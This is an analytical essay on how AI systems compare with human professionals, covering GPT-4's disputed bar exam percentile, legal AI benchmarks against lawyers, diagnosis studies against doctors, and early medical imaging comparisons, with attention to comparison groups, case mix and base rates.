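Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 an official practice set of 200 multiple-choice questions and the written questions from the July 2022 bar exam. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with a national average of about 68%, which converts to 157 points. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the written answers, which averaged 4.2 out of 6. The researchers list 140 points for these answers, which matches a simple proportion (4.2/6 of 200). The total is 297, one point below the 298 that OpenAI reported.

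On the real exam, states scale written marks so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice scores, rather than converting them by simple proportion. The scaled value of a 4.2 mark therefore depends on how well the other examinees wrote.

The percentile first appeared in a footnote to the draft of Katz and colleagues' paper, which said a chart "generally available online" would place GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the benchmark was the Illinois exam of February 2019. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the Uniform Bar Exam, publishes no percentiles, so people estimate them from charts that Illinois released when it still ran its own, similar exam. The February 2019 chart puts 290 points at the 85th percentile and 300 at the 90th, so GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 89th.

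OpenAI's report then described the result as being in the top 10% of test-takers, without mentioning February or Illinois. Martínez checked the sources the report lists for its exam percentiles and found nothing about the Uniform Bar Exam.

University announcements added to the confusion. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reported a score of 75%, "good enough to place in the 90th percentile", which pairs the multiple-choice score with the percentile for the whole exam. A nearly identical announcement, Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on GPT-4 evaluation paper*, put the same 75% in the top 15%. Katz is affiliated with both institutions.

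### The same score in four groups

Martínez kept GPT-4's score fixed and changed the people. The table gives its percentile in each group.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-timers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

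The last row's whole-exam figure of 45 comes from the detailed results in Martínez's paper. The abstract gives 48, which the detailed results list for a score of 300.

The two Illinois rows need the fewest assumptions because each comes straight from a chart of real scores. They show roughly how GPT-4 would have ranked among everyone who took the exam in a given month. July is better for a claim about "test-takers" in general, although it also includes people repeating the exam, about 23% of July test-takers nationally.

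Nobody publishes the distribution of first-timers' scores, so Martínez had to estimate it. He assumed that the scores follow a bell curve. Official data give first-timers an average of 143.8 on the multiple-choice part, and because states scale the written part to match, he doubled this to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

standard deviation = (pass mark − average) ÷ z

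Here z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the pass mark, calculated from the share of people who fail. The standard deviation comes to about 35 points. Combining a national average with one state's pass rate is a little risky, but it hardly affects this row, because any standard deviation from 30 to 40 points would put GPT-4 between the 60th and 64th percentiles of first-timers.

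The last row follows from the same curve. Out of every 100 first-timers, about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 score below GPT-4. So 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%, score below GPT-4. This figure is more sensitive to the spread, and the same range of 30 to 40 points gives 41% to 49%.

The 15th percentile for the written part is the least reliable number in the table. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written part, as if they had all failed the exam. But some of them passed because of a high multiple-choice score, and GPT-4 wrote better answers than they did. Martínez acknowledges that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors on the two parts to balance out. They probably don't, because GPT-4's written score was only 5 points above the cutoff and its multiple-choice score was 23 points above it. If scores on the two parts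 have a correlation of 0.7, GPT-4's written answers would still be at only about the 20th percentile of those who passed.

Martínez calls the people in the last row "qualified attorneys", but they are new graduates who passed on their first attempt, after months of preparation. Including lawyers who needed a second attempt would raise GPT-4's rank. No row in the table compares GPT-4 with practising lawyers, and many with twenty years' experience would presumably struggle with the exam if they had to sit it tomorrow.

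GPT-4's percentile can depend almost as much on the prompt as on which test-takers it is compared with. Martínez retested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice part and closely reproduced the original result, with 75.6% correct. Accuracy fell to 70.9% with only a bare instruction to answer the question, and rose to 79.5% with worked examples and a more detailed prompt. Among first-time test-takers, 70.9% falls at the 64th percentile and 79.5% at the 87th.

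### Doubts about the essay marks

Martínez also questions the written score itself. Official graders receive training, follow detailed marking guidelines, and practise on 30 anonymous essays until they agree on the marks. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by the state of Maryland. These came from people who passed, but Maryland doesn't disclose their marks, so it is unclear what an answer of similar quality should earn.

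The researchers also knew that they were marking GPT-4's work, so they sent samples to other lawyers, who gave marks at least as high. That is some reassurance, but those lawyers had no official guidelines either. The researchers also lightly reworded each part of an essay question and gave it to GPT-4 separately because this produced more detailed answers, but people taking the exam don't get this help.

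Two of the four researchers also had a commercial interest in the result. They worked for Casetext, a legal software company, and Ambrogi reported when GPT-4 came out that Casetext's new assistant, CoCounsel, ran on it. This is a good reason to want independent graders, though it doesn't show that the marks were too generous.

None of these doubts seriously threatens the claim that GPT-4 passed. It had 27 or 28 points to spare in most states, so the essay marks would have to be badly wrong for it to have failed. Its percentile is much less robust. Martínez calculates that 9 fewer points on the written part would lower GPT-4's rank there from the 48th percentile of July test-takers to the 31st.

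### The reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called the figure conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which they suspected had harmed students' learning.

Throwing out high essay scores may have made the 297 points conservative, but it doesn't affect whether to compare them with February or July scores. The pandemic argument is relevant to that choice, but it requires a very large effect. The 90th percentile on the July chart is 320 points, so July scores would have had to fall by about 22 points for GPT-4 to reach the 90th percentile. That is equivalent to 11 points on the multiple-choice part alone. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) reports that the national average on that part fell by 1.7 points between July 2025 and July 2026, and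 treats even that drop as a sign that pass rates will decline.

Some later coverage is unclear about who made the claim. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* states that Katz and colleagues reported no percentile. The main text of their final version gives none, but a footnote in the draft gave one, and two of the researchers defended it. OpenAI's mistake was to repeat an unofficial estimate as a fact about test-takers.

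### Newer models on law exams

GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that three newer models, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 bar exam questions. They therefore answered roughly 89% to 94% correctly. If the questions were about as hard as the ones GPT-4 answered, all three would be in the top few percent of first-time test takers on the multiple-choice part. Descrybe was launching a rival product, so it had little reason to overstate their scores.

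On some exams, models still do better on multiple-choice questions than on written answers. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compares models with the top scorers on Indian law exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four multiple-choice exams, by an average of 14 to 25 points on three of them. On written papers from the qualifying exam for lawyers who file cases in India's Supreme Court, it was about level with the human answers in ethics but mostly behind in procedure and leading cases.

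The same study shows how much a written score can depend on the grader. On the procedure questions, five graders gave the human answers from 69 to 98 marks and Gemini's from 63.5 to 72. Depending on the grader, the two could be nearly tied or 30 marks apart.

*TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that five models reached the admission threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, and that three of them came close to the average score of admitted candidates. AI models marked the written answers. Reporting both the threshold and the average is helpful because a model can pass the exam and still score well below the typical person who passes.

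Law professors at the University of Maryland have tried a more natural comparison by grading a model's answers to their own exams on the same curve as their students'. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 earned grades from B to A+, as TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports, while GPT-4-turbo had earned D to B+ three semesters earlier. A year later, GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better than o3, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since A+ is the highest grade, but o3's lower grades left room for improvement.

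*AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The professors were answering in their own field, which makes them a much stronger reference group than people sitting the bar exam.

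### What passing the bar shows

States use the bar exam to keep out people who lack minimum legal knowledge, not to rank those who pass. Martínez points out that scoring far above the pass mark brings no professional benefit. A high percentile therefore partly reflects how many test-takers stopped preparing once they felt confident of passing.

The exam also can't test everything a lawyer does, so it tests knowledge. This works reasonably well for people, because anyone who sits it has usually spent seven years at university and can be expected to ask a client a sensible question or notice that a document is missing. We can't assume the same of a model from its score, because it doesn't have that background.

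Memory is another difference. People take the exam without books, so much of the difficulty lies in remembering the law. In *AI and the Bar Exam*, Oranje (2023), who runs testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 did not get a perfect score, arguing that a system with access to so much legal expertise should be able to find all the answers. That underrates how hard it is to apply a rule to unfamiliar facts, and GPT-4 did make mistakes of that kind. But Oranje is right that the exam partly tests recall, which is far less of an obstacle for a model.

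The exam's practical tasks come closest to legal work, but they supply all the law that test-takers need. The exam therefore can't show whether a model would find the right case in a database or invent one. To test that, evaluators need to give lawyers and AI systems the same professional work.

### Lawyers who thought it was ordinary work

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published two such comparisons in 2025. The first, in February, covered seven tasks, including summarising documents, answering questions about them, building a chronology, and redlining (marking changes in a contract). LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that law firms supplied more than 500 examples. The lawyers didn't know they were part of a study, because their assignments looked like normal client requests. This should have made their effort realistic,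 which is rare in human baselines. An automated system marked the answers from both the lawyers and the AI tools.

The best AI tool beat the lawyers on four tasks and tied with them on chronologies at 80.2%. The lawyers did better on redlining and on research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. On the EDGAR task, they scored 70.1% and the only AI tool that entered scored 55.2%. The tools were 6 to 80 times as fast as the lawyers. One of them, Harvey, made 30 to 1,500 calls to AI models for each query.

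### Vendors who could choose and withdraw

Each vendor chose which of the seven tasks to enter. Harvey entered six, leaving out EDGAR research. CoCounsel, now owned by Thomson Reuters, entered four, which included neither of the tasks on which the lawyers outperformed the AI tools. After Vals AI had written the report, LexisNexis withdrew from every task except legal research.

It is reasonable to let vendors choose their tasks, since a tool built for summarising contracts may not be designed to search company filings. The scores on each task are still valid, but an average over the tasks a vendor chose is hard to compare with any other score. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* advertises CoCounsel's average of 79.5% as the highest of all the vendors, but that average covers four tasks, while Harvey's covers six.

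The same page is wrong to say that CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than 10 points on each of its four tasks. One of those tasks was building chronologies, on which the lawyers scored 80.2% and no tool did better. In the original report, the lead of more than 10 points seems to have been meant as an average across the four tasks.

Withdrawals are a more serious problem than choosing tasks, because a vendor can withdraw after it learns its score, an option the lawyers don't have. Suppose ten tools each have an even chance of beating the lawyers, and those that lose withdraw. Readers would see only about five tools, all of which beat the lawyers, even though the original ten were no better than the lawyers overall.

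This could well have happened in the second study, published in October. Vals AI's *VLAIR* confirms that any vendor could remove its product before publication. At least one major vendor took part but chose not to publish its results, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). LexisNexis, which had kept only its legal research entry from the first study, does not appear either. Vals AI also discloses that at least one vendor in the study is its customer.

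### Two hundred research questions

The October study compared three legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers from an American law firm on 200 questions, one of which Vals AI later dropped. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool that didn't use generative AI. Vals AI does not say how many lawyers took part or how their individual scores varied, so the results can't show what share of lawyers each tool would beat.

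At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. Overall, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the AI products scored 78% to 81% and the lawyers 71%. The lawyers' accuracy score comes from a press release by Alexi, one of the vendors.

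The marking probably favoured long answers. Law firms had listed what a correct answer should contain, and the lawyers often lost marks by leaving some of it out. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% because they barely explained the exceptions, while every AI product scored at least 80%. Vals AI suggests that lawyers tend to write shorter, more commercially focused answers. A client might prefer those, but could have needed the exceptions on this question.

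The lawyers did better when a question depended on professional context. One such question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised that it concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%, while some of the AI products took it to be about real estate.

Vals AI writes that the AI products exceeded the lawyers' baseline on 75% of the questions, but this figure doesn't fit the others in its report. According to Vals AI, the products led by an average of 31 points where they did better than the lawyers and trailed by 9 where they did worse. Combined with the 75%, those margins would give AI an overall lead of about 21 points, yet the reported lead is between 5 and 9. The 75% may instead be the share of questions on which AI scored above 69%, the lawyers' overall average. If the two margins are right, the AI products did better than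 the lawyers on only about 40% of the questions, and they lead overall because they won by much more than they lost by.

Artificial Lawyer argues that the lawyers would have done much better with stronger incentives and a supervising partner who sent back weak answers. That is plausible, and many law firms work this way. But the AI products also worked under less than ideal conditions, with one prompt per question and no follow-up.

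The study didn't cover research for court filings, although Tara Waters, who worked on it with Vals AI, told Artificial Lawyer that this is where public chatbots have caused the biggest problems. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported cases of practitioners using AI to prepare court documents that contained invented citations or incorrect legal analysis.

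## Language models and doctors diagnosing published cases

Tests of AI in medicine, like those in law, have moved from exam questions towards professional work. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, says that AI has become very good at multiple-choice medical tests, but that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*).

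King's colleagues built a test that starts with almost no summary of each case. In their 2025 results, an AI system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of difficult published cases and practising doctors 19.9%, a gap of about 66 percentage points. When other researchers compared a model with doctors on emergency patients at a Boston hospital, the model led by 4 to 19 points.

### Cases chosen because they teach

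The difficult cases come from clinicopathological conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). At these teaching sessions, a doctor reasons aloud about a puzzling patient before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have tested diagnostic programs on these cases since the 1950s. The cases suit this purpose because they are hard and well documented, and each has a known answer.

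The published cases are also very unlike those seen in a clinic. Some patients have a common illness such as Covid-19 pneumonia, but one is a newborn whose low blood sugar came from a tumour. None of them is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the cases can't show how often a doctor or a system would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have one. Much of the skill in general practice is recognising that a patient needs no further tests.

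### Questions, priced tests and one answer

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 consecutive NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025 into interactive exercises. The diagnostician, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat, swelling and bleeding near her tonsils, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

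A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case and releases a finding only when someone asks for it. If the published case doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, from which people could tell that they were on the wrong track. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

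Each round of questions costs $300, and tests cost what a large American health system charges, which discourages ordering every scan. OpenAI's o3 scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient's care would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. Microsoft's best system also runs on o3, so o3 might score it too generously. But when doctors scored 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with o3 on only five, and they considered o3's score too strict on four of those.

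Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five members of a medical panel. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one tracks costs and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and made the correct diagnosis for $795.

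| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 85.5% figure comes from a version that runs several panels in parallel and has another panel choose the final answer. That version spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors. The version with a budget spent less than the doctors and scored 79.9%, so extra testing explains little of the lead. The panel format doesn't explain much of it either, since o3 scored 78.6% without one.

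The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI scores cover all 304. SuperGLUE's human baselines had a similar fault, but here the mismatch probably puts the AI systems at a disadvantage, because they tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 were published after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers.

### Twenty-one generalists without a search engine

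The 21 doctors practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions into a chat window and had no time limit, but spent about 12 minutes per case. The best doctor scored 41%, lower than even GPT-4o.

As with GPT-4 and the bar exam, the rank depends on who is in the comparison group, and in this study it also depends on what the doctors were allowed to use. Nori and colleagues told them not to consult search engines, language models or other outside sources. The original cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. Some search engines also now show AI-written summaries, so the doctors' scores might have partly measured AI. These are good reasons to block the open web but weaker reasons to withhold textbooks, which could have helped the doctors without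 giving them the published case.

The cases also required generalists to do specialists' work. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer normally refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and settles the diagnosis. The exercise didn't allow referrals. A doctor who identifies the right category of disease but gets its cause or location badly wrong receives a 3, which counts as a failure. The score of 19.9% therefore measures how often generalists could finish the diagnosis alone and from memory. In practice, they might have sent many more of these patients to the right specialist.

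A revised version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, let doctors use references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors scored 22% on the NEJM cases without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. If some of the doctors found the published cases online, 36% overstates their diagnostic ability. The restriction on references inflated the original gap but was not its main cause.

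The absence of specialists may matter more, and neither version tests its effect. Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on the claim. For a remote clinic with no specialist nearby, the right comparison is a generalist with good reference books. A claim as broad as the title of Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* requires comparison with a team that includes the relevant specialists.

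The existing data would allow a partial test. The doctors gave 764 diagnoses for the 56 cases, or nearly 14 per case. Researchers could pool the diagnoses for each case and compare the group of generalists with the system, which also combines answers, in its case from several panels.

### From teaching cases to emergency admissions

The *Science* version also added 325 cases from emergency admissions. In ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the scores are as follows:

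| | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, doctors with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 |
| Emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 |

MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors shrank by 14 points on the emergency cases. Nearly 11 of those points came from the doctors doing much better, and the rest came from MAI-DxO doing slightly worse. If these doctors had no references, their score should be compared with 22% rather than 36%, which makes their improvement even larger.

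This result is to be expected, because the journal's editors look for patients who puzzled good doctors. People and models find different problems hard, so choosing cases this way lowers the human score more than the AI score, even though nobody chose them with AI in mind.

The emergency cases are more typical, but they still don't match the mix of patients a clinic sees. They include only people ill enough to be admitted to hospital, not those whom the emergency department examined and sent home. The *SDBench* page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues describes the source records as closer in form to discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. The gatekeeper hides the conclusion, but someone had already decided which findings were worth recording.

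### Winning on the teaching set and losing in the clinic

An invented example shows how much the mix of cases can matter. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 95% of patients with common diseases and 30% of those with rare ones. An AI system manages 92% and 80%. Overall accuracy is an average weighted by how many patients of each kind there are:

accuracy = share common × accuracy on common + share rare × accuracy on rare

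| | Common diseases | Rare diseases | Teaching set, 80% rare | Clinic, 2% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 95% | 30% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| AI system | 92% | 80% | 82.4% | 91.8% |

The system gets nearly twice as many teaching cases right as the doctor but is about two percentage points less accurate in the clinic. It is 50 points more accurate on rare diseases and 3 points less accurate on common ones, so the two are equally accurate when 50r = 3(1 − r), where r is the share of patients with a rare disease. That gives r = 3/53, or about 5.7%. The system is more accurate overall only when the share is higher than that.

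However, a clinic may care more about which diseases are missed than about overall accuracy. Among 1,000 of its patients, 20 have a rare disease, of whom the system would correctly diagnose 16 and the doctor 6. But the system would misdiagnose about 29 more of the 980 patients with common diseases than the doctor would. That could be a good trade if the rare diseases are deadly and the common ones mostly clear up by themselves. It might be better for the doctor to see everyone and consult the system when stuck. Teaching cases are quite good evidence for that use, because they resemble the cases where doctors get stuck.

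Adding healthy people could change the comparison between the system and the doctor again. If the system wrongly diagnoses a disease in 6% of them and the doctor in 2%, the system will raise 40 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy people, each leading to worry and follow-up tests. Scores on the NEJM cases can't be used to measure this difference, because those cases include no healthy people.

These studies provide no evidence that current systems are worse than doctors at diagnosing common diseases. Testing that requires patients who were not chosen because their cases were interesting, and Brodeur and colleagues came closer to such a test.

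### Written cases with borrowed human scores

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, on several sets of written cases, including 143 NEJM conference cases. For these, the model received the case information at the start and listed possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases, and the first suggestion was right in 52%. Accepting any diagnosis on the list added about 26 points, so the 78.3% isn't directly comparable to Microsoft's results, which are based on one final diagnosis per case. No doctors took this part of the test, so it doesn't show how the model compares with them.

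For other written cases, the researchers reused doctors' scores from earlier studies. The advantage of o1-preview varied greatly:

- On 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, it earned full marks for its written reasoning 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 for attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) and 16 for doctors in training. But its lists of dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss were not significantly more complete than theirs.
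- On five cases about how to manage a patient, its median score was 86%. Doctors with ordinary references scored 34%, and those who could also use GPT-4 scored 41%.
- On six diagnostic cases that nobody had ever released publicly, its median was 97% and that of doctors with ordinary references was 74%. The estimated difference was 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so the data are just compatible with no advantage at all.

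Reusing old scores provides a large human baseline on the same cases without testing more doctors. The management cases, for example, had 199 responses from doctors who could use ordinary reference materials. But there were only five of these cases, too few to represent medicine no matter how many doctors answered them. Marking the model's answers separately from the doctors' also means that one set of markers could be stricter than the other.

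The paper nevertheless reports "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". That claim is too strong for the 143 conference cases, which had no human scores, and for the six diagnostic cases, where the advantage was not statistically significant. In another experiment, on estimating the probability of disease, o1-preview mostly performed about as well as the older GPT-4.

### Seventy-nine emergency patients

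The emergency study used 79 randomly selected patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages, as more information became available. Two other doctors marked the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often each one's lists contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

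| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | o1's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% | 11.4 and 17.7 |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% | 8.8 and 19.0 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% | 3.8 and 11.3 |

o1 led the better doctor by nine patients at triage, seven after the assessment and three at admission. Each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so the three-patient lead could easily be luck. The model's lead at every stage is encouraging, but the three results aren't independent because they come from the same 79 patients.

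The lead of o1 over the Boston doctors is much smaller than the lead on the Microsoft cases, probably partly because of the case mix. A list of diagnoses is also easier to get right than a single answer, which leaves less room to improve on a good score, and the Boston doctors did not have to work out which tests to order. Because o1 dates from 2024, a current model might well have a larger lead.

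The masking of the lists seems to have worked. When asked whether a list came from a person or a model, one marker answered "can't tell" 83.5% of the time and the other 84.6%. The first marker identified the source correctly in 14.8% of cases, which suggests that nearly all of this marker's guesses were right. Any resulting bias could affect only about a sixth of the first marker's decisions.

These patients are a better sample of hospital medicine than the NEJM cases, because nobody picked them for their difficulty. But the percentages at the last stage are consistent with a total of 79, so every patient appears to have been admitted. As in Microsoft's emergency set, people who could safely go home are missing. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs treatment first and where each patient should go, which is often more urgent than naming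 the disease.

The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026 without the word "superhuman" in its title. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the journal version covers 76 emergency cases, and the model scored 67.1% at triage, against 50.0% and 55.3% for the doctors, so it still led the better doctor by nine patients.

News coverage made it easy to confuse the study's different parts. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) quotes Raj Manrai, one of the researchers, as saying that the model beat "our very large physician baseline". That baseline was for the written cases, while the comparison on real emergency patients involved two doctors. The model worked only from the health records available at each stage, without speaking to patients, and its second opinions did not guide anyone's treatment.

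### Trials with patients

A randomised trial published in 2026 tested a chatbot with real patients but did not compare its diagnoses with doctors'. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes the chatbot, PreA, which takes a patient's history, suggests preliminary diagnoses and tests, and writes a report for a specialist. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields at two health centres. Patients used PreA alone, used it with help from staff, or went straight to the specialist.

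Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it, a 29% reduction. Specialists' average rating of care coordination rose from 1.73 to 3.69, and patients found it easier to communicate. Staff support made no difference to these outcomes, so patients could evidently manage the chatbot without help.

The randomized trial of PreA is stronger evidence of practical usefulness than any score on written cases, because random assignment makes the groups comparable and the patients were seeking care for themselves. It does not show that PreA diagnoses as well as a doctor. A shorter consultation helps only if the specialist still reaches the right conclusion. The specialists could also presumably tell which patients had arrived with a report, and this may have influenced their ratings.

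Microsoft plans to work with Beth Israel Deaconess on a more direct comparison. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with those doctors make independently. Lapid reports that the study will concern triage in emergency waiting rooms. Some people in waiting rooms turn out to have nothing seriously wrong, so the study could measure false alarms, which researchers cannot do with the NEJM cases. Microsoft has not given a start date.

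## Medical image reading, from selected test sets to a screening trial

Medical imaging has moved furthest from testing AI on selected cases to testing it on ordinary patients. In 2017, two groups at Stanford University reported that neural networks matched specialists, one at recognising skin cancer and the other at finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each group compared its network with doctors on a few hundred stored images. In January 2026, Swedish researchers published the main results of a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening that included about 106,000 women.

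### Skin lesions that doctors had already biopsied

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained a network on about 129,000 images and compared it with dermatologists on three tests.

| Test | Malignant images | Benign images | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common skin cancers or harmless growths | 65 | 70 | 25 |
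| Melanomas or moles, in ordinary photographs | 33 | 97 | 22 |
| Melanomas or moles, through a dermatoscope | 71 | 40 | 21 |

For each image, the dermatologists chose whether to reassure the patient or to biopsy or treat the lesion. They saw only the image, not the patient's history or the rest of the skin.

Every lesion in these tests had a biopsy result, which gives a reliable answer but also affects which lesions appear. Doctors don't biopsy most harmless moles, so the benign images were presumably of lesions that had worried somebody. The researchers write that they drew 140 images at random from each of three larger collections and removed the unclear ones. That procedure alone can't explain the 71 melanomas in the dermatoscope test, because only 88 of the 1,010 images in its collection were malignant, and a random draw of 140 would contain about 12.

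The researchers scored the network and the dermatologists by sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader clears. The network gives each image a probability of cancer, and lowering the threshold for an alarm raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Plotting the network's two scores at every threshold produces a curve, while each dermatologist has a single pair of scores. Most of the dermatologists fell below the curve, which means the network would have beaten each of them on both measures at some threshold.

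The network also beat the dermatologists' average, but that average is easier to beat than it seems. Suppose one doctor has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, another has 70% and 95%, and both are exactly on the network's curve. Their average is 82.5% on both. Because such curves bulge outwards, the network might reach 87% on both, so averaging would make two doctors who are as good as the network look worse. This can't explain the whole result, since most of the dermatologists were individually below the curve.

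"Dermatologist-level" therefore reasonably described how well the network sorted these images. Esteva and colleagues called for tests on the full range of lesions doctors see in practice.

### Pneumonia without an answer key

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) tested their network on 420 chest X-rays, which they say were drawn at random from a public collection of 112,120. Four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years' experience read the same images. The radiologists had no patient information or side views, although the paper cites evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view.

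Neither CheXNet nor the radiologists had any patient information. This put the radiologists at a greater disadvantage, because they may rely on a patient's history every day, while CheXNet was never trained to use it.

There was also no independent record of who had pneumonia. The researchers instead measured how well each reader agreed with the others, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × images that both readers mark as pneumonia ÷ (images the first marks + images the second marks)

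CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387, a statistically significant difference. The paper concludes that the network performs "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists", but one of the four radiologists scored higher than CheXNet, at 0.442.

Each radiologist's score includes agreement with CheXNet as well as with the other three radiologists. The F1 score between two readers is the same whichever one is treated as the reference, so the radiologists' average agreement with each other can be calculated from the published scores. It is only about 0.37, lower than their average agreement with CheXNet. This would happen if CheXNet's judgements tended to fall in the middle of the four opinions. It doesn't show who was right about the patients.

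A year later, the group tested a successor against a better standard, the majority vote of three chest specialists (*Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018). Nine other radiologists read the same images. Of the 14 conditions tested, the radiologists were significantly better at three and the network at one, with no significant difference on pneumonia. The radiologists took an average of 240 minutes to read 420 images, or about 34 seconds to check each image for all 14 conditions.

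For this test, the researchers selected images so that each condition appeared at least 50 times. A set with extra cases of disease is called enriched. Enrichment is useful because a random sample of a few hundred images might contain hardly any cases of a rare condition.

### How the share of disease changes an alarm

Enrichment makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in practice. If p is the share of images that show disease,

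share of alarms that are correct = p × sensitivity ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

The table applies this to 1,000 images and a reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Diseased | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the images diseased | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 1% of the images diseased | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The reader is equally good in both rows. The second row has so many healthy people that a 10% error rate among them produces 11 false alarms for every correct alarm.

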